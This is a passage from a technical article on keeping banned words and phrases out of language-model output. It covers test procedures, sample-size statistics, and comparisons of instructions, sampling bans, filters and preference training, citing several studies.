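For a passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 5%, $\ln(1/q)$ is about 150. The smallest total budget tested was 20, which limits the probability of copying the passage to about 14%. Because the guarantee still permits a good deal of copying, the measurements are better evidence that the method works. He et al. also offer a version with a stricter, worst-case guarantee, which wrote more fluently but got more facts wrong. They warn that neither version proves that a text doesn't infringe copyright.

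Anchored Decoding prevents copying only of material that the safe model doesn't know. Both models are likely to produce a stock phrase that also appears in openly licensed text, so the method doesn't suppress it. It can therefore replace a blocklist of protected passages, but not a blocklist of tired phrases or forbidden words.

### A test procedure

An operator can check for all of these problems with one set of prompts. Most should come from real use, and some should be prompts that normally produce the banned content. A separate group should ask for that content in another language, layout or style.

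1. **Generate each reply with and without the ban, using the same random seed.** With a mask, the two versions usually stay the same until the ban first matters, so a comparison shows what it changed. Some servers give slightly different results even with a fixed seed, for example when requests share a batch. Running the version without a ban twice shows how much of the difference comes from this.
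2. **Count violations in the raw text, then in the normalized text.** Under a hard ban, a single match in the raw text means that the software has an error. A match that appears only after normalization is a variant that the machine should probably have blocked. The text should be in the form that readers see, with formatting marks already applied.
3. **Count near variants.** For single words, compare lemmas. For longer passages, count the edits between the output and the banned text. Cooper and colleagues counted up to five edited tokens in a 50-token passage as a near-copy in one of their tests. Wei and colleagues also measured the longest shared sequence and the total length of all shared sequences, which reveals a long copy broken up by small changes.
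4. **Have a judge look for the banned meaning.** The judge can be a person or a language model, and should see a description of the meaning instead of the word list. Replies from both versions should come in random order without labels. If the judge is a model, people should check a sample of its decisions. In *CopyBench*, the model that looked for borrowed events found 87% of those that people found, but about a third of its reports were wrong.
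5. **Log the remaining mass at every step, along with the phrase responsible for the mask.** The replies with the lowest values are the ones to read first, since near-copies and broken words tend to start at those steps. With backtracking, the number and length of the returns serve the same purpose.
6. **Run harmless text about minorities, medicine and sex education through the matcher.** Every match is a sentence that the model would have been unable to write.

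Comparing replies with and without the ban also shows whether the ban reduced the unwanted meaning. If the judge finds that meaning in 8% of replies without the ban and 7% with it, the ban has mostly changed the wording.

### How many outputs to check

Finding no violations in a test doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If each output has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

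$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if 3,000 outputs contain no violations, the rate is at most about 0.1%. A service that generates a million replies a day could still produce up to 1,000 violations, and lowering that limit to ten would take 300,000 outputs without a violation. Cooper and colleagues use the same formula to show that detecting a near-copy that a model produces with 1% probability takes about 300 samples.

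If the test does find violations, the limit rises:

| Violations in 3,000 outputs | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The rule assumes that the outputs are independent and that the prompts resemble those in real use. A prompt that causes one violation will often cause more, so ten replies to each of 300 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent outputs. Treating them as 300 gives a safer limit of 1%. If the judge misses 13% of real violations, the limit for 3,000 clean outputs rises from 0.1% to about 0.115%. The rule doesn't cover deliberate attempts to get banned content, since an attacker chooses the prompts that work.

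Testing for near-copies of one important passage by random sampling can take a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a near-copy probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000 samples. They instead use beam search to collect the most likely continuations, then add up the probabilities of those close to the passage. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples, and in one example it found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. An operator can run the same search with the ban switched on. The total is a lower limit, so a high value shows that near-copies get through, but a low one doesn't rule them out.

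## Choosing between a ban in sampling, an instruction, a filter and training

A ban in sampling is one of four ways to keep a phrase out of a model's output. An operator can also tell the model not to use the phrase, check each finished reply and reject those that contain it, or train the model until it stops producing the phrase. An instruction is the easiest to try because it takes one line in the prompt and works with any service, but the model may not follow it.

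### How often instructions fail

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this with 2,500 prompts that each have one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use that word. Rana grouped the 40,000 answers by how likely the word was without the instruction:

| Probability without the instruction | Prompts | Answers that still used the word |
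|---|---|---|
| below 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

These are the corrected figures. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version of the paper, so older citations may give different numbers.

Telling a model not to use a word can make that word more likely. In 624 prompts, the model's most probable answer broke the rule, and in 27% of those the instruction had raised the word's probability. The instruction also raised it in 13% of the 1,876 prompts where the model obeyed, which makes about one prompt in six overall. The effect was strongest in 62 prompts where the word was unlikely before the instruction but the model used it anyway, with an average increase of 41 percentage points. In most failures, however, the instruction lowered the probability too little or hardly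 changed it.

An earlier paper, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), calls this effect the pink elephant problem, because people find it hard not to think of something they have just heard mentioned.

Rana's test is harder than most real bans because no other word fits. A mask would keep "Paris" out of a one-word answer about the capital of France, but the answer would then be wrong. In ordinary prose, the model can usually use other wordings.

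### Larger and reasoning models

Rana tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so evidence on larger models comes from other experiments. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X". The forbidden word was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no such difference, so the effect doesn't simply grow with model size. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of having just mentioned the word.

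A model instructed to avoid certain words can leave them out and still write about something close to the forbidden subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* that Llama 3.1 8B avoided the forbidden words, but its texts were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts from prompts that never mentioned it. This matters when the aim is to ban a subject, but hardly at all when it is only to ban a word.

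Large models follow simple word bans well, even in long conversations. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models read a file of eight rules at the start of a debugging session. After 25 turns, four large models still obeyed "never use the word 'however'" in 90% to 100% of cases. Models obeyed a ban on bullet points much less reliably. Mistral Large 3's compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16.

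The number of other instructions also affects how reliably a model obeys a ban. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types that included forbidden words. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half of its replies once there were seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Each added rule reduced compliance with structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with rules about words and letters. A single forbidden word is therefore among the easier instructions to follow, but a long system prompt makes it less reliable.

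### Instruction, ban and steering on the same task

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues compared instructions with sampling bans on the same 194 Italian cards. The models were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, which ran with and without written reasoning. Besides the fixed token mask and the backtracking check on complete words, there were two other methods:

- **Instruction.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and ruled out any word with the same root.
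- **Steering.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, identified the features linked to each forbidden word. The software then altered those features while the model wrote. Only Gemma was part of this test.

The table shows how often a description obeyed all the rules, including the rule against giving away the target word:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
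|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed token mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Steering was the least reliable method. A forbidden word appeared in 31% of Gemma's descriptions and a related form in another 12%. In the sample that people read, 45% of the steered descriptions switched into another language, compared with 6% under the sampling bans.

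With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B did better under the instruction than under either ban because it used the target word less often. The bans didn't block that word, which appeared in 7.7% of descriptions with the fixed mask and 12.4% with backtracking, but in only 2.1% with the instruction. Candussio and colleagues used a plain prompt and one with the forbidden list, and they describe the list as part of the instruction condition. The models under a ban therefore seem to have received the plain prompt, with no sign that they were playing Taboo. The instructed model could use its reasoning to plan a description that fitted the game. Under a ban, the software removed the obvious related words, and the model sometimes used the target word instead.

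The 97.4% is therefore weak evidence that instructions keep forbidden words out better than bans do. Forbidden words or related words appeared in 1.5% of the instructed model's descriptions and in none with the fixed mask. They also appeared in 1.5% of descriptions with backtracking, though a correctly enforced hard ban would have allowed none. Adding the target word to the ban list would probably have closed most of the gap.

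Candussio and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions worked as clues. Gemma, acting as the judge, had ten guesses at each word:

| Method | Gemma's descriptions | GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| Instruction | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| Fixed token mask | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Steering | 21.1% | not tested |

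People guessed 38% of the words from descriptions written under a sampling ban, 31% under steering and 23% under an instruction. The instruction apparently made the models more cautious and their clues vaguer. For GPT-OSS-20B, though, the bans' small advantage may come from the descriptions that revealed the target word.

The fixed mask could also block pieces of unrelated words, which these scores don't capture. On one card, the forbidden phrase was the exclamation "per la miseria". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including pieces of "larghezza" ("width"). The mask blocked an average of 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card, while backtracking blocked none in advance.

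### Filters after generation

A filter searches the finished reply for banned phrases. If it finds one, the application can generate another reply, ask the model for a rewrite or return a refusal. The filter needs only the text, so it works with services that hide their models' probabilities. It can also consider the whole reply, for example by allowing a phrase inside a quotation. If the application refuses when its attempts run out, the listed strings never reach the reader. This guarantee is as strong as a hard ban's, but both methods miss variants that aren't listed.

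Regenerating a reply until it lacks the phrase is a form of rejection sampling, so it adds little computation when the phrase is rare but doubles it on average when half of the replies contain the phrase. In the second case, backtracking usually takes less computation because it regenerates only a few tokens instead of the whole reply.

An average failure rate can make retries look more effective than they are. Suppose that 44% of replies fail, as in Rana's highest group. If every prompt failed at that rate, five attempts would all fail for 1.6% of requests. If half the prompts never failed and the other half failed 88% of the time, the average would still be 44%, but five attempts would all fail for 26% of requests. Rana found wide differences between prompts, so an operator should measure retries on individual prompts. At a temperature of zero, retrying the same prompt normally produces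 the same text.

In Vasileva's tests on prompts with several rules, choosing the best of five replies or asking the model to correct its own reply let models handle only one or two more rules. The rewritten reply should therefore go through the filter too.

Filters also work badly with streaming because the application has to either hold back the whole reply or check and release it one sentence at a time.

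For fixed phrases, the filter should be a string search, not a language model. Boffa and You (2025), in *Large-Scale Constraint Generation*, asked models whether a sentence contained any word from a list, or a related form of one. Accuracy fell sharply as the list grew to 1,000 words. One model sometimes reported a word as present because it had just written that word in its reasoning. A string search such as Aho-Corasick doesn't make this mistake. A language model is useful as a filter when the ban concerns a meaning that no list can capture.

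Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, combined a filter with training. They trained Llama 3 8B to produce a special reset token when its reply became unsafe and then start again, and the server discards everything before the token. On prompts chosen to provoke unsafe replies, 1.5% of replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. Readers waited about one second longer for the first word on these prompts, and useful output per second fell by 12%. A logit bias of −5 on the reset token removed most of the delay and left safety at a similar level. But a reset happens only if the model produces the token, so this method can't guarantee that a given phrase stays out.

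### Training the phrase away

Training changes the model's parameters, so the operator does it once and later requests need no extra work. A common method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its original behavior.

Paech and colleagues developed *Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO) to train models to avoid stock phrases. Each training example comes from the Antislop sampler's records and is an unfinished text that stops just before a banned phrase. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara", a name that models greatly overuse, and the preferred ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

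Let $y_j$ be the logit of token $j$ during training and $y_j^{\text{ref}}$ its logit in the original model. For the rejected token $r$ and each preferred token $c$ in the set $C$, the lead of the preferred token is $\Delta_c = y_c - y_r$. The first part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}$$

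Here $m$ is the required lead. The weight $w_c$ equals $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1. With the default $m = 2$, a preferred token that trails the rejected one by 3 has a weight of 1 and a penalty of about 5. At a lead of 1, the weight is 0.5 and the penalty is about 1.3. At a lead of 2, the preferred token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, and its weight drops to 0, so training stops pushing the two apart.

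Two further terms keep the other changes small:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\right)^2 \qquad L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

$T$ contains the rejected and preferred tokens, whose logits can move by up to $\tau$ without a penalty. $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, whose logits are penalized for any movement. The total loss is $L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$, where the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. The penalties apply to logits because lowering one token's probability automatically raises all the others, so a penalty on probabilities would push unrelated logits to compensate.

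Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same examples:

| Training and list length | Patterns suppressed | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
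| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at each list length. Its largest loss on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was 3.1 points with the shortest list, and it had no loss with the longest, so the differences on that test may partly reflect variation between training runs. Language models graded both kinds of writing, and the long stories ran to about 30,000 tokens.

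The table's setting of $\beta = 0.1$ exaggerates DPO's damage to the text. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, $\beta = 1$ kept DPO's quality loss below 1%, but suppression fell to 74.7%, against 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO also depends on its settings. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the point at which training stops pushing, writing quality collapsed to 19.6 and the model repeated single words.

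With 1,000 patterns, FTPO suppressed 89% in Mistral Small but only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model tended to become repetitive, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. FTPO is always a soft ban. For example, the trained Gemma could still use a banned phrase when the prompt asked for it. Banning one set of phrases can also make others more frequent, so the pipeline includes a second round of generation to find them.

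### Combining the methods

The most useful combination is an instruction and a sampling ban on the same phrase. In Rana's highest group, the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80%, so a mask alone would leave at most 20% for other answers. With the instruction, 44% of answers still used the word, so a mask would leave about 56% on average. The instruction also lets the model plan a sentence that doesn't need the phrase. If naming the word in the instruction makes it more likely, the ban still blocks it, but the mask then removes more probability and near variants may become more common.

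Telling the model about a very severe ban doesn't prevent malformed output. In the missing-vowel test by Melcer and colleagues, the prompts stated the rule, and masking still produced words like "unches". The Taboo experiment apparently had no condition that combined a ban with the instruction, so an operator should compare the combination with the ban alone.

The instruction doesn't have to include every banned phrase. A thousand phrases of 20 characters would add about 4,000 tokens to every prompt, so it is more practical to name the few that trigger the ban most often and leave the rest to the sampler. Rana suggests describing a category instead of naming the word, but didn't test this. The rest of the prompt shouldn't conflict with the ban, as it would if it described tools the model can't call.

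Training also reduces the sampler's work. A sampler that checks every 20 tokens and goes back 100 times in a 1,000-token reply has a generation ratio of about 2. If training removes 90% of the phrases, the sampler goes back about ten times and the ratio falls to 1.1. A string filter after either method takes almost no compute and catches phrases that get through because of bugs in the ban's software.

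### Comparison and decision order

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost per request | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | none | the prompt | a few more prompt tokens | vaguer text; can make the word more likely |
| Hard ban in sampling | listed patterns never appear | token probabilities, or a server with a ban setting | low for a mask; repeated tokens for backtracking | skewed or broken wording |
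| Filter that refuses after its last attempt | listed patterns never reach the reader | the finished text | another full reply after each failure | delays, refusals, poor fit with streaming |
| Training | none | the model's parameters | none | possible loss of other abilities; retraining for a new list |

An operator can choose in this order:

1. Decide whether the ban concerns exact wording or a meaning. For a meaning, use an instruction and a filter that judges content, because a phrase list will miss paraphrases.
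2. Generate replies to real prompts without a ban and count how many contain the phrase.
3. Add an instruction and count again. If occasional violations are acceptable and the rate is low enough, stop here.
4. If the phrase must never reach the reader but is now rare, add a string filter with a limit on attempts and a refusal at the end. This suits replies that the application doesn't stream.
5. If the phrase is still common, or the application streams its replies, use a hard ban in sampling and keep the instruction. A logit bias is enough for a word whose forms are all single tokens. Longer phrases need backtracking or a mask that tracks partial matches.
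6. If the list is long and stable, the traffic is heavy and the operator controls the model's parameters, train the phrases away. Keep the hard ban for any that must never appear.
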